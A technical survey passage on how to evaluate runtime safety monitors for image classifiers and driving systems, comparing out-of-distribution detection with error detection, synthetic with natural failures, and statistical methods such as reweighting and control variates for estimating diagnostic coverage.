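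A test suite that lacks one kind of input can therefore distort the coverage estimate and lead a developer to choose the wrong monitor. On digits, MDSA averages 0.93 over adversarial, corrupted and invalid images, and softmax entropy averages 0.79. When ambiguous images are included at equal weight, MDSA falls to 0.78 and softmax entropy rises to 0.83. The order also reverses for clothing, though only by about 0.01. Weiss and colleagues recommend combining several monitors.

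The ambiguous images are synthetic too, and some represent natural ambiguity poorly. In a manual review of 300 images from each set, the researchers found few bad digits, but one was a clear 0 given a high probability of being a 1 because of a faint line inside it. Many clothing images blended items that nobody could confuse in reality, such as a shoe and a bag. For vehicles, they consider confusion between a pick-up and an SUV realistic, but not between an SUV and a bicycle. They suggest asking people to compare AmbiGuess images with those in ordinary data sets. Until someone does so for street scenes, an AUROC of 0.97 on blended digits is little evidence of how likely a monitor is to flag a real ambiguous shape at dusk.

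## Monitors tested on synthetic conditions and on actual errors

When Weiss and colleagues compared monitors on ambiguous, corrupted and adversarial images, they checked whether a monitor gave those images higher alarm scores than ordinary ones, not whether the classifier got each image wrong. Researchers often test monitors this way, especially those that look for out-of-distribution inputs. But a car's monitor has to catch wrong outputs, and a monitor's results on the two tests can differ considerably even on the same images.

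### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Suppose a developer uses a fog detector to warn of errors by a pedestrian detector, and tests both on 1,000 clear street images and 1,000 foggy ones. The pedestrian detector gets 50 of the clear images and 300 of the foggy ones wrong. If the fog detector raises an alarm on every foggy image and no clear one, it recognizes fog perfectly. But it catches only 300 of the pedestrian detector's 350 errors, or 86 percent, and 700 of its 1,000 alarms are for images the pedestrian detector got right.

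In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) trace such differences to two kinds of input. An out-of-distribution detector accepts familiar inputs that the network gets wrong and rejects unfamiliar inputs that it gets right. They call the set of inputs that a network handles correctly its scope, and argue that researchers should score monitors on how well they find inputs outside it. Each network has its own scope, which changes with retraining.

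The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images is also partly a matter of choice. In one example, moderate brightening reduced a network's accuracy by about 13 percent, but it still classified more than 80 percent of the images correctly. A developer could count these images as either familiar or unfamiliar, and a monitor's score would depend on that choice. Scoring the monitor on whether it detects the network's errors avoids this problem as long as the correct label is clear. With extreme brightening, even a person may not be able to tell whether a picture shows a dog.

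### An ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters. Their familiar data came from three collections of small images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs of objects and animals in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains images of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three showed classes the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the familiar test images, and three contained copies altered by adversarial attacks. Testing these 27 pairings with two network designs gave 54 test cases.

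They first simulated an ideal detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one, by using their knowledge of which set each image came from. On images of new classes, all its alarms were justified, since a network cannot give the right answer for a class it never learned. But in at least half of the 18 cases with new classes, it missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors. All the missed errors were on familiar test images. With altered images and adversarial attacks, it missed a larger share, and many of its alarms were unnecessary.

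The ideal detector catches every failure on an unfamiliar image and none on a familiar one, so its overall detection rate depends on the mix of images. Let w be the share of familiar images, e the network's error rate on them and a its error rate on unfamiliar images. The share of errors that the ideal detector catches is

a(1 − w) / (a(1 − w) + ew)

The table shows the result for a network that gets 5 percent of familiar images wrong.

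| Share of familiar images | Errors caught if the rest show new classes (a = 100%) | Errors caught if the rest show fog (a = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 86% |
| 90% | 69% | 40% |
| 99% | 17% | 6% |

The detector looks useful on a test set that is half fog, but it would give almost no protection to a car that meets fog in one image out of 100. The 7 percent that Guérin and colleagues report therefore depends on their image sets and is a poor guide to the share of errors missed on a road.

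The experiment proves that a perfect score on unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee high coverage. It does not measure how far an actual monitor's coverage falls short, because the ideal detector by definition ignores errors on familiar images, while actual monitors flag some of those errors.

### Ranking six monitors in two ways

Guérin and colleagues then tested six actual monitors. Two examine the network's internal activity:

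- The Mahalanobis monitor measures how far the activity is from the typical activity for each class.
- Outside-the-Box records the range of activity during training and flags anything beyond it.

The other four use the network's output. One uses the highest class probability, and another calculates an "energy" score from all the raw outputs. The remaining two compute the same two scores after applying ReAct, a method that limits unusually high activations in the last layer.

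The researchers tested statistically whether one monitor in each pair consistently beat the other across the 54 cases. They did this once for detecting unfamiliar images and once for detecting errors, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at detecting unfamiliar images. The benefit of ReAct was also easiest to see when the researchers scored error detection. A developer who chose a monitor by its ability to recognize unfamiliar images could therefore choose the wrong one for catching errors.

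For every monitor except Outside-the-Box, the researchers used the alarm threshold that best balanced catching errors against avoiding unnecessary alarms. Finding this threshold requires knowing which outputs are wrong, but a developer has to set it before the car meets new conditions, so these monitors would probably do worse in service.

Judging a monitor by the errors it catches can also change how developers build it. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should accept these images because the network was trained on them, but a monitor for errors should not learn to treat them as normal. When Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box without such images, its average detection rate for errors rose from 75 to 77 percent, and the share of justified alarms stayed at about 68 percent.

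### From altered images to accidents

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), several of the same researchers ran a smaller experiment with only one kind of alteration. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10. It classified 79 percent of the test images correctly. They then changed the brightness of all 10,000 test images. They built two monitors that look for unusual features in an image, one using features from the classifier and the other using features from a separate autoencoder, and set both to reject 30 percent of the training images.

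The following rates are calculated from the published results, which give each outcome as a share of all images.

| Monitor | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Features from the autoencoder | 57% | 45% |
| Features from the classifier | 23% | 23% |

The monitor that used the classifier's features flagged errors no more often than correct outputs, so it did no better than random alarms. The autoencoder monitor was much better at detecting changed brightness. When half the test images were altered, it flagged about 69 percent of the altered ones. That figure overstates its usefulness, because the monitor flagged only 57 percent of the errors and almost half of the correct outputs.

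Even a detection rate for errors can mislead about safety. A second experiment simulated a car that brakes when its network detects a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun glare and noise. The monitor watched for low image contrast and for objects that suddenly appeared in the network's output. It flagged 76 percent of the images on which the network made an error and raised false alarms on only 6.5 percent of all images.

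However, without the monitor, about eight of the 53 runs ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented only half of these. It also reduced the share of time the car spent driving by 80 percentage points. One alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a small share of false alarms ended most runs early. The simulated car could stop instantly, which a real car cannot.

The third experiment used a drone that must choose an emergency landing site. Its monitor caught 80.5 percent of the unsafe sites the network proposed. Comparing the sites finally chosen with and without the monitor showed that it removed only about a third of the total hazard. Rejecting a safe site can also be dangerous, because a drone with no other site opens its parachute wherever it is. As in the study by Terrosi and colleagues, the result depends on what the whole system does after an alarm.

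### Corrupted and unaltered photographs

An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021), covered more conditions. It tested three monitors on 79 data sets with one small network and concluded that they were no more accurate than a random monitor. Most of its scores measured whether a monitor flagged altered or unfamiliar images. It measured the monitors' effect on the network's answers only for familiar images, so it does not show how many errors on altered images the monitors caught.

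Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, scored monitors on errors under a wider range of conditions: ordinary test images, the 15 common corruptions at five severities, new classes, and unfamiliar members of known classes. In the last condition, for example, the network should still recognize an ape as an ape when its breed was missing from the training data. The photographs in that condition are unaltered, but the researchers created the gap in the training data.

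Their main score is the error rate among the outputs the monitor accepts, averaged over all possible alarm thresholds. The table gives the results for one type of network, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-100, in errors per 1,000 accepted images (lower is better).

| Monitor | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Unfamiliar members of known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 14.2 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 238 |
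| Largest raw output | 23.5 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 226 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.4 | 83.4 | 158 | 219 |

The Mahalanobis monitor had the best score of the three on new classes. On corrupted images, its score was 21 percent worse than the simplest monitor's, which uses the highest class probability. On unaltered photographs of unfamiliar members of known classes, its score was more than twice as bad. The same monitor scored best of the three on both the corrupted images and the unaltered photographs, but the corruption test gave little indication of how badly the Mahalanobis monitor would do on the photographs.

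This is close to the comparison a developer needs, but the score depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the monitor, so it cannot be converted into a detection rate.

Across the data sets, monitors based on the highest class probability were the best or close to the best on everything except new classes. Several monitors designed to recognize new classes lost their advantage on corrupted images and on unfamiliar members of known classes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that researchers have tested such monitors on too few of the conditions that cause failures.

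Errors on ordinary test images did not always predict the results on new data either. In a collection of human tissue slides from several hospitals, a monitor that learns when to abstain scored 4.08 on slides from familiar hospitals, against 10.1 for one that uses the highest class probability. The order reversed on slides from a new hospital, where the scores were 218 and 143. Results on this collection varied so much that the researchers averaged ten training runs. A developer who replaced every synthetic failure with an error from a held-out test set could still rank the monitors incorrectly for new data.

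Rounding error alone can make a new monitor seem better than the simplest one. Large networks are often so confident that a computer rounds their highest probability to exactly 1, which makes many right and wrong answers look equally certain. On CIFAR-10, more precise arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting the vision transformer's errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

### Errors in medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, studied only errors on unaltered images similar to the training data. They compared nine confidence scores on six image collections: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. In a hospital, a doctor could review the images with low scores.

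None of the nine methods consistently beat the highest class probability at finding errors in the medical images, although several had beaten it at recognizing unfamiliar inputs in earlier papers. The result was the same with two more network designs, which were tested only with the methods that did not need demanding special training. Combining several networks made the classifications more accurate but did not consistently make the remaining errors easier to find.

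Bernhardt and colleagues do not recommend any one method, and advise developers to evaluate a monitor carefully on their own task before using it. Even the simplest score had an AUROC above 0.75 on every collection, which is substantially better than chance. But when the alarm threshold allowed false alarms on 20 percent of correct outputs, the share of errors missed was still very high on most collections. The researchers did not test unfamiliar inputs themselves. They contrast their results with those of earlier papers that used different images and networks, which is weaker evidence than testing the same monitor on both unfamiliar inputs and actual errors.

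They also warn against judging a monitor by calibration, which measures whether, for example, outputs with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. In a simulated example, two models gave the same answers, but one always reported a confidence of at least 90 percent. Its calibration was far worse, yet both models had the same AUROC for detecting errors, 0.82, because their confidence scores ranked the answers in the same order. A developer could correct for the inflated confidence by choosing a higher threshold.

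Bernhardt and colleagues disagree with Jaeger and colleagues about how to score monitors. Jaeger and colleagues include the network's accuracy in the score because some monitors require changes to the network. A change that makes the network worse may add errors that are easy to catch, and so raise the monitor's apparent detection rate. Bernhardt and colleagues exclude accuracy as far as possible because a better network can make an ordinary monitor look good. Their score is closer to diagnostic coverage, while Jaeger and colleagues' score is closer to the number of undetected failures. A developer who is allowed to change the network needs both scores.

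### Repeating published results

Many of the monitors discussed so far were designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) instead examined three tools for detecting errors directly. The study used held-out data that had not been deliberately altered. It tested the tools on 29 small networks for tables of numbers, such as bank records, and one network for CIFAR-10 images.

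SelfChecker raises an alarm when most of the layers it examines indicate a different answer from the network's final one. On the image network, it flagged 1,251 of 1,955 errors (64 percent) and 239 of 8,045 correct outputs (3 percent). This nearly matched the result originally published for the same network.

Prophecy learns rules about the neuron activity that accompanies right and wrong answers. At first it flagged only about 5 percent of the image network's errors, probably because it had learned from training data on which the network made few errors. When it learned from a more balanced set of right and wrong answers, it flagged 74 percent of errors, but also 18 percent of correct outputs.

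The third tool, DeepInfer, derives conditions that an input should meet for the network's answer to be reliable. Pinconschi and colleagues could reproduce only some of its published results, partly because its code contained fixed values and inconsistent scripts. They rank it best on average in their comparison, but this ranking is doubtful because their published counts for DeepInfer imply that the image network made 4,401 errors, when it actually made 1,955.

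The study included no synthetic failures, so it cannot show whether a synthetic test would have overstated the tools' coverage. It does show that the detection rate on natural errors can depend heavily on how a developer prepares the monitor. A much lower detection rate on natural errors than on synthetic failures might therefore have causes other than unrealistic synthetic failures.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

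Recent papers have mostly clarified what different monitors detect. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into three groups and applies the scheme to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first group checks whether the aircraft is within the conditions its designers specified, such as daylight. The second rejects images unlike the training data, even if they were taken within those conditions. The third looks for signs that the network is wrong, including on ordinary images.

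Dario and colleagues call difficult inputs "threats" because they can cause failures but do not always do so. A test on threats can therefore contribute to a coverage figure only if it records which threats made the network fail. Some failures have causes that do not appear in the image, and Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring the surroundings, the flow of data and the network's outputs as well as the sensor data.

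*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticizes many of the same monitors for a different reason. A classifier's uncertainty measures how unsure it is about which known label to assign, not whether the image comes from an unfamiliar source. A classifier may be very sure that an unfamiliar animal is a dog. This is a defect when the goal is to detect unfamiliar images, but it may be an advantage in a safety monitor, because doubt about the label is more closely related to the chance of an error. This could explain why the highest class probability did so well in the experiments by Jaeger and colleagues and by Bernhardt and colleagues.

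Other papers address alarms raised by harmless changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that some methods for estimating a network's error rate assume that new data will cause more errors, so they raise alarms even when the network performs well. According to *Monitor and Recover* (2025), systems become too cautious to be practical if they stop whenever their input changes. The paper recommends monitoring safety directly and trying to recover usable data so that the system can continue.

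Researchers can avoid artificial alterations by training a network on one collection of images and testing it on another. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses this approach for overhead images. The paper notes that two collections can differ in several ways at once, so the test does not isolate the change a particular system would meet in use. The differences are natural, but which ones occur together still depends on the collections the researchers chose.

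### Which way the bias goes

To show that a synthetic test overstates coverage, researchers need to compare a monitor's detection rates on synthetic and natural failures at the same alarm threshold. Most of the experiments described here instead compare the share of unfamiliar images flagged with the share of errors flagged. They show that the first figure should not be reported as coverage. They provide much less evidence about detection rates calculated only on altered images that the network gets wrong, which is how a developer would normally measure detection of synthetic failures.

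Synthetic conditions can also be harder than unaltered ones. Jaeger and colleagues tested a smaller network on CIFAR-100 with the simplest monitor. There were 289 errors per 1,000 accepted outputs on corrupted images, compared with 230 on unfamiliar members of known classes. Part of this difference may be because the network made more errors on the corrupted images, so those errors were not necessarily harder to detect. The evidence is clearer for failures that a program selected for high confidence, such as the KuK images that got past existing defences. In some experiments, hand-planted software faults were also harder to detect than mutants.

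None of these studies compares a monitor's detection rate on synthetic failures with its rate on failures recorded in service. Their natural errors come from labelled test images. Even where the laboratory results agree, it therefore remains uncertain whether synthetic failures overstate or understate a monitor's detection rate in a car on the road.

### Planted and natural errors in code

Programs that detect bugs in code raise a similar problem, and natural bugs are easier to collect than natural driving failures because developers record their corrections. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) examined neural networks that learn from bugs planted in correct code, typically wrong variable names or swapped function arguments. Such detectors could reach about 90 percent accuracy on planted bugs, but when they scanned real software, fewer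 than 10 percent of their warnings were correct.

The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them does not necessarily mean that the detector became worse at finding bugs. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of functions with a bug and 10 percent of functions without one. On a test set in which half the functions have a bug, 90 percent of its warnings are correct. In a real project with bugs in 100 of 10,000 functions, it still flags 90 of the 100 buggy functions, but it also flags 990 bug-free ones, so only about 8 percent of its warnings are correct.

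The rarity of real bugs could thus explain such a drop even if planted and real bugs were equally easy to detect. He and colleagues also attribute the problem to differences between planted and real bugs, and improved their detector by training it first on planted bugs and then on real ones. For the same reason, many false alarms in service do not prove that a safety monitor has low coverage.

The evidence from language models that review code is more encouraging. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code, using examples in which people had planted subtle bugs. They tested it on code with errors that another language model had made by accident. Human judges preferred its reviews to those written by people in 63 percent of cases. It also helped find hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless.

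Training on planted bugs seems to have helped the model find natural ones. However, a preference for one review over another does not measure the detection rate, and the hundreds of errors found do not show how many it missed. Calculating coverage would require finding the missed errors by another method.

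## Estimating real coverage from synthetic and natural failures together

Nobody has published a conversion factor between a monitor's detection rate on synthetic failures and its rate on failures in service, so a developer needs at least some natural failures of the monitored network to estimate diagnostic coverage. Synthetic failures can make the estimate more precise or show how it would change with a different mix of failures, but every way of using them relies on an assumption that only natural failures can test.

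### Where natural failures come from

The easiest natural failures to collect are the network's errors on held-out labelled images. The developer must also not have used these images to train the monitor or set its alarm threshold.

In a silent trial run, the network and monitor process live camera images while a person drives, and the car records their outputs without acting on them. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian the network did not report, reviewers have found a failure. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method called log replay, in which developers run newer software on recordings from human-driven cars. Some developers also reconstruct the recorded scene in a simulator so the car can take a different path.

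Incident reports cover failures with serious consequences, but many contain too little information. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 Tesla crashes and set 489 aside because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, the driver assistance system was not in use, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024).

### How a monitor can hide its own misses

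To save storage, a car may keep camera images only when something unusual happens. If the monitor's alarm triggers the recording, the archive will contain the failures that the monitor caught and none of those it missed. A developer who calculated coverage from this archive would get 100 percent for any monitor.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs when doctors perform the definitive test mainly on patients whose screening result was abnormal, which, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, makes the screening test look too sensitive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

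| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 67 detected cancers out of 117, or 57 percent.

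The correction works only if doctors chose patients for biopsy based solely on the scan result. It is also unstable when doctors find few missed cancers. If they had found two missed cancers instead of five among the 40 biopsies, the corrected figure would be 77 percent, and with one, 87 percent. Cronin and Vickers also examined a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent for a cervical cancer test. The study had found no missed cancers, and a single one would have reduced the figure to 70 percent.

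A developer can apply the same correction by reviewing a random sample of the images for which the monitor raised no alarm. This is impractical for a good network. If the network fails once per 1,000 hours and the camera takes ten images per second, there is one failure for every 36 million images. Reviewers can instead look at moments when the network reported an empty road but the radar reported an obstacle or the driver braked. They will find only failures that the radar or the driver detected, so the estimate will be too high if the monitor tends to miss the same pedestrians as the radar and the driver.

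Crash reports have the opposite bias. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns a monitor already in use in Teslas that is supposed to warn the driver when glare or airborne particles degrade the cameras' view. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla calculated that an updated monitor might have affected three of nine crashes.

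The nine cases are failures that the older monitor handled badly, because when it warned a driver in time, there was usually no crash to report. The updated monitor's coverage could therefore differ from 33 percent. NHTSA adds that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

### How many natural failures a developer needs

As shown earlier for 99 percent coverage, a monitor with coverage c detects all of n independent failures with probability cⁿ. To support a claim of coverage c with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs this probability to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

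n ln c ≤ ln 0.05

Since ln c is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln c

The table gives the results for the three coverage bands of IEC 61508 and the number of failures needed if the monitor misses one. The driving time again assumes one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours.

| Coverage to support | Failures needed with no miss | Failures needed with one miss | Driving time with no miss |
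|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 6,000 hours |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 29,000 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 hours |

A monitor that only just meets its claimed coverage will usually fail such a test. If its true coverage is 95 percent, it has a 23 percent chance of detecting 29 failures in a row. The developer also has to fix the number of failures and permitted misses in advance, because anyone who keeps testing will eventually get a run with no misses.

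The failures must be independent. If the network misses the same pedestrian in 200 consecutive images, that counts as one failure. Failures at the same junction on the same foggy morning may also share a cause.

Suppose a monitor detects 48 of 60 natural failures, or 80 percent. The exact binomial 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 67.7 to 89.2 percent. If the true rate were 67.7 percent, the chance of detecting 48 or more of the 60 failures would be 2.5 percent. If the rate were 89.2 percent, the chance of detecting 48 or fewer would also be 2.5 percent.

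Suppose the same monitor also detects 9,500 of 10,000 synthetic failures. The interval around this 95 percent runs from 94.6 to 95.4 percent, but it covers only the sampling error in drawing failures from the generator. Generating another 10,000 synthetic failures would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the natural rate. The natural failures support only the 60 percent band, and they are strong evidence against the 90 percent band in which the synthetic result seems to put the monitor.

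A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, normally needs only a lower limit on coverage. The 60 natural failures give a lower limit of 69.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. This limit applies to the roads, seasons and software version the failures came from.

### Adjusting the mix of synthetic failures

Sorting the failures in this example by type shows where the two rates differ:

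| Failure type | Synthetic failures detected | Natural failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor degradation | 6,860 of 7,000 (98%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Unfamiliar objects | 1,860 of 2,000 (93%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Ordinary-looking inputs | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| All | 9,500 of 10,000 (95%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |

Reweighting gives each type its natural share, which removes the part of the bias that comes from a wrong mix. The shares among the natural failures are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the reweighted rate is

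0.2 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.93 + 0.6 × 0.78 = 0.85

The developer needs natural failures only to count the types, so it can also use reports without usable camera images. Uncertainty in the three shares changes the coverage estimate by only about two percentage points in either direction. That precision is misleading, because the calculation assumes that natural failures are detected at the same rates as synthetic ones. The developer may claim about 85 percent coverage in a safety case only if it can justify that assumption for every type and the mix of failures stays the same.

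*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses reweighting in a traffic simulator. Simulated drivers make several types of human error, each with its own probability, and the method adjusts these probabilities until crash types occur in the same proportions as in real crash statistics. The method assumes that doubling the probability of an error doubles the crashes it causes. Even when the proportions match, a simulated crash may develop differently from a real crash of the same type, which matters for a monitor that has to recognize the danger in time.

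### Claiming only the worst type's rate

If the developer doesn't know the natural shares, they can claim the lowest detection rate of any type, 78 percent in the example, because no mix of these types can have a lower average. The claim still depends on the natural rates being no lower than the synthetic ones. In the earlier example of bias, the developer would have claimed 70 percent, the lowest synthetic rate, when real coverage was 67 percent.

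Natural failures let the developer make a safer claim. The lower 95 percent confidence limits for the three types are 66, 56 and 60 percent, so the developer can claim at least 56 percent coverage for any mix of them. The limits don't need to be stricter to account for there being three, because the claim is wrong only if the limit for the type with the lowest true coverage is too high, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

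This protection lowers the limit by about 14 percentage points, from 69.6 percent for the current mix to 56 percent. That may be worthwhile for a car that will drive in many cities, although 56 percent is below even the lowest band.

### Leaving one failure type out of tuning

A monitor's developers usually know which synthetic failures they will test it on, and may train it on similar ones. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) train a monitor entirely on degraded images. They apply haze and blur to photographs of German road signs, at several strengths and in combination, then measure the sign classifier's accuracy on each degraded set. The monitor learns to predict an image's accuracy band. For example, accuracy above 90 percent could mean normal operation, and accuracy below 20 percent an emergency stop.

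Vardal and colleagues suggest evaluating the monitor on external data or by k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts and tests on each part after training on the others. If the split is random, every part contains both haze and blur, so the test cannot measure how well the monitor works on a kind of degradation missing from its training data.

Leaving a whole type of failure out of training shows how much the monitor's detection rate depends on having seen that type. The developer trains one version of the monitor without any haze, sets its threshold for the usual false alarm rate and tests it on failures caused by haze, then does the same with another version for blur. If the detection rate on haze drops from 95 to 60 percent when haze is left out, the 95 percent depended heavily on the monitor having trained on haze.

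The monitor that goes into the car normally trains on every type, unlike the versions tested in this way. Haze and blur also resemble each other more than either resembles an overturned truck. A developer who treats the 60 percent as an indication of performance on new natural failures has to assume that those failures differ from the known types no more than the known types differ from one another. A safety case can use the result as evidence that the monitor generalizes, but not as a coverage figure.

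Like the ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs described earlier, a monitor that predicted the accuracy bands perfectly would miss errors on clear images, because those images are all labelled "normal operation". The developer therefore has to count detected errors separately.

### Keeping only the hard synthetic failures

A developer can also discard synthetic failures until the rest are as hard to detect as natural ones. Measuring difficulty with the monitor under test would be circular. If the monitor detected 80 percent of natural failures, the developer would remove easy synthetic failures until it detected 80 percent of the rest, then report the figure already measured on natural failures.

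An older monitor can serve as the measure instead. Suppose it detects 90 percent of the 10,000 synthetic failures but only 60 percent of the natural ones. The developer keeps all 1,000 synthetic failures it missed and a random 1,500 of those it detected, so that it detects 60 percent of the reduced set too. If the new monitor detects 98 percent of the synthetic failures that the older one detected and 68 percent of those it missed, it detects 95 percent of the full set and 86 percent of the reduced set.

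This reweights by difficulty instead of cause, and it assumes that the same failures are hard for both monitors to detect. The experiments by Weiss and colleagues cast doubt on this, because monitors based on output probabilities and monitors based on internal activity had trouble with different images. The 86 percent figure can support a comparison between monitors of a similar design. Anyone presenting it as coverage in a safety case would have to show that the match in difficulty also holds for the new monitor, which requires testing it on natural failures.

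### Correcting the natural rate with reconstructed failures

Pairing natural failures with synthetic copies lets a developer correct the coverage estimate even if the monitor detects the two at different rates. Suppose a developer has recorded 1,260 natural failures from a fleet but kept full camera images for only 60 of them, chosen at random. For the others, the developer kept the positions of road users, the weather and the light. The developer can then run the monitor on the real images of those 60 failures and on simulated copies of all 1,260.

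Of the 60 natural failures, the monitor detects 48 (80 percent). It detects 51 of their copies (85 percent) and 88 percent of the other 1,200 copies. The 60 failures therefore seem to have been slightly harder than average, by chance, and the natural rate should go up a little. The method of control variates makes this adjustment:

adjusted rate = y − β(x − X)

Here y is the detection rate on the real images, x the rate on their copies and X the rate on the remaining copies. The factor β sets how much of the difference between x and X to apply, and its best value depends on how closely the real and simulated results agree within pairs. If the monitor detected both versions of 46 failures, only the real version of two, only the copy of five and neither version of seven, the correlation is 0.61 and the best β is about 0.65. The adjusted rate is 0.80 − 0.65 × (0.85 − 0.88), or about 82 percent.

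Let n be the number of pairs, k the number of additional copies and ρ the correlation within pairs. With the best β, Luo, Yang and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate, compared with using the natural failures alone, is

1 − (k / (k + n))ρ²

In the example, this is 0.65, so the 60 pairs and 1,200 copies give about the same precision as 92 natural failures. The next table shows the effect of correlation when the number of copies is very large.

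| Correlation within 60 pairs | Remaining variance | Natural failures that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 66 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 94 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 316 |

It doesn't matter if copies are always somewhat easier to detect, because the same advantage appears in both x and X and cancels out. But if the monitor is equally likely to detect a copy whether or not it detects the real failure, the copies are useless, even if it detects 80 percent of both.

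The additional copies must represent the same population as the pairs. If the developer's larger set were the 10,000 synthetic failures from the earlier test, which had a detection rate of 95 percent, the formula would raise the estimate to about 87 percent. Most of that increase would come from the large share of sensor degradation in the test set. The developer may therefore claim the corrected rate in a safety case, with its confidence interval, only if both the pairs and the additional copies are random samples of the failures in operation.

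### Results from driving and robotics

Luo, Yang and colleagues tested control variates with recordings of real drives and a simulator that reconstructs them. They estimated the car's average distance from the nearest vehicle and its average deviation from the centre of the lane. They had 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 additional simulations for intersections, and 75 pairs and 423 additional simulations for curved roads. The correlation between real and simulated values exceeded 0.9 for both quantities, and the variance of the estimates fell by 69.5 to 82.9 percent.

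For a four-legged robot, the method reduced the variance by less than half a percent because the correlation between real and simulated speed errors was only 0.07. The researchers then used 40 of the 200 pairs to learn how the simulated error related to the real one at different speeds, which increased the reduction to 6 percent.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a closely related method called prediction-powered inference. It treats the simulated result as a prediction of the real one and corrects it by the average difference between paired simulated and real results. In its basic form, β is always 1. They used their system, SureSim, to estimate how well a robot arm picks up and places various objects, with 60 paired trials in each experiment.

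With a correlation of 0.72, simulation narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 and cut the number of real trials needed by more than 25 percent. With a correlation of 0.59, it cut the number by more than 20 percent. Without the most difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials needed. Nearly all the remaining trials were similar in difficulty, so the simulator could not predict which would go badly. The same could happen with a set of natural failures that are all of one type.

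Badithela and colleagues warn that the usual intervals for control variates may be too narrow in small samples, because the developer has to estimate the variance from the same few pairs. SureSim uses intervals that are valid for any sample size. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), choosing β from the data improves the estimate only above a minimum number of real cases, and makes it worse if the correlation is zero. A developer who can guess the correlation in advance can use *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to plan how many real cases to collect.

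Later work applies the same idea more widely. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reconstructs real robot scenes in simulation to create the pairs. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for pairs by training a network to predict real results from data on other regions, simulators or earlier software versions. Using results from the United States to help evaluate a driving network in Germany reduced the variance by 15 to 20 percent. Using results from five earlier versions of a driving network reduced it by 38.4 percent for the current version, although that experiment used a detailed simulation in place of real driving.

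The final estimate in *X4Val* still requires samples from the place where the car will operate, so the developer can't use scenes chosen because they looked dangerous without correcting for that selection. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), for example, uses control variates and tests of a cheaper system to find scenes in which another system is likely to fail.

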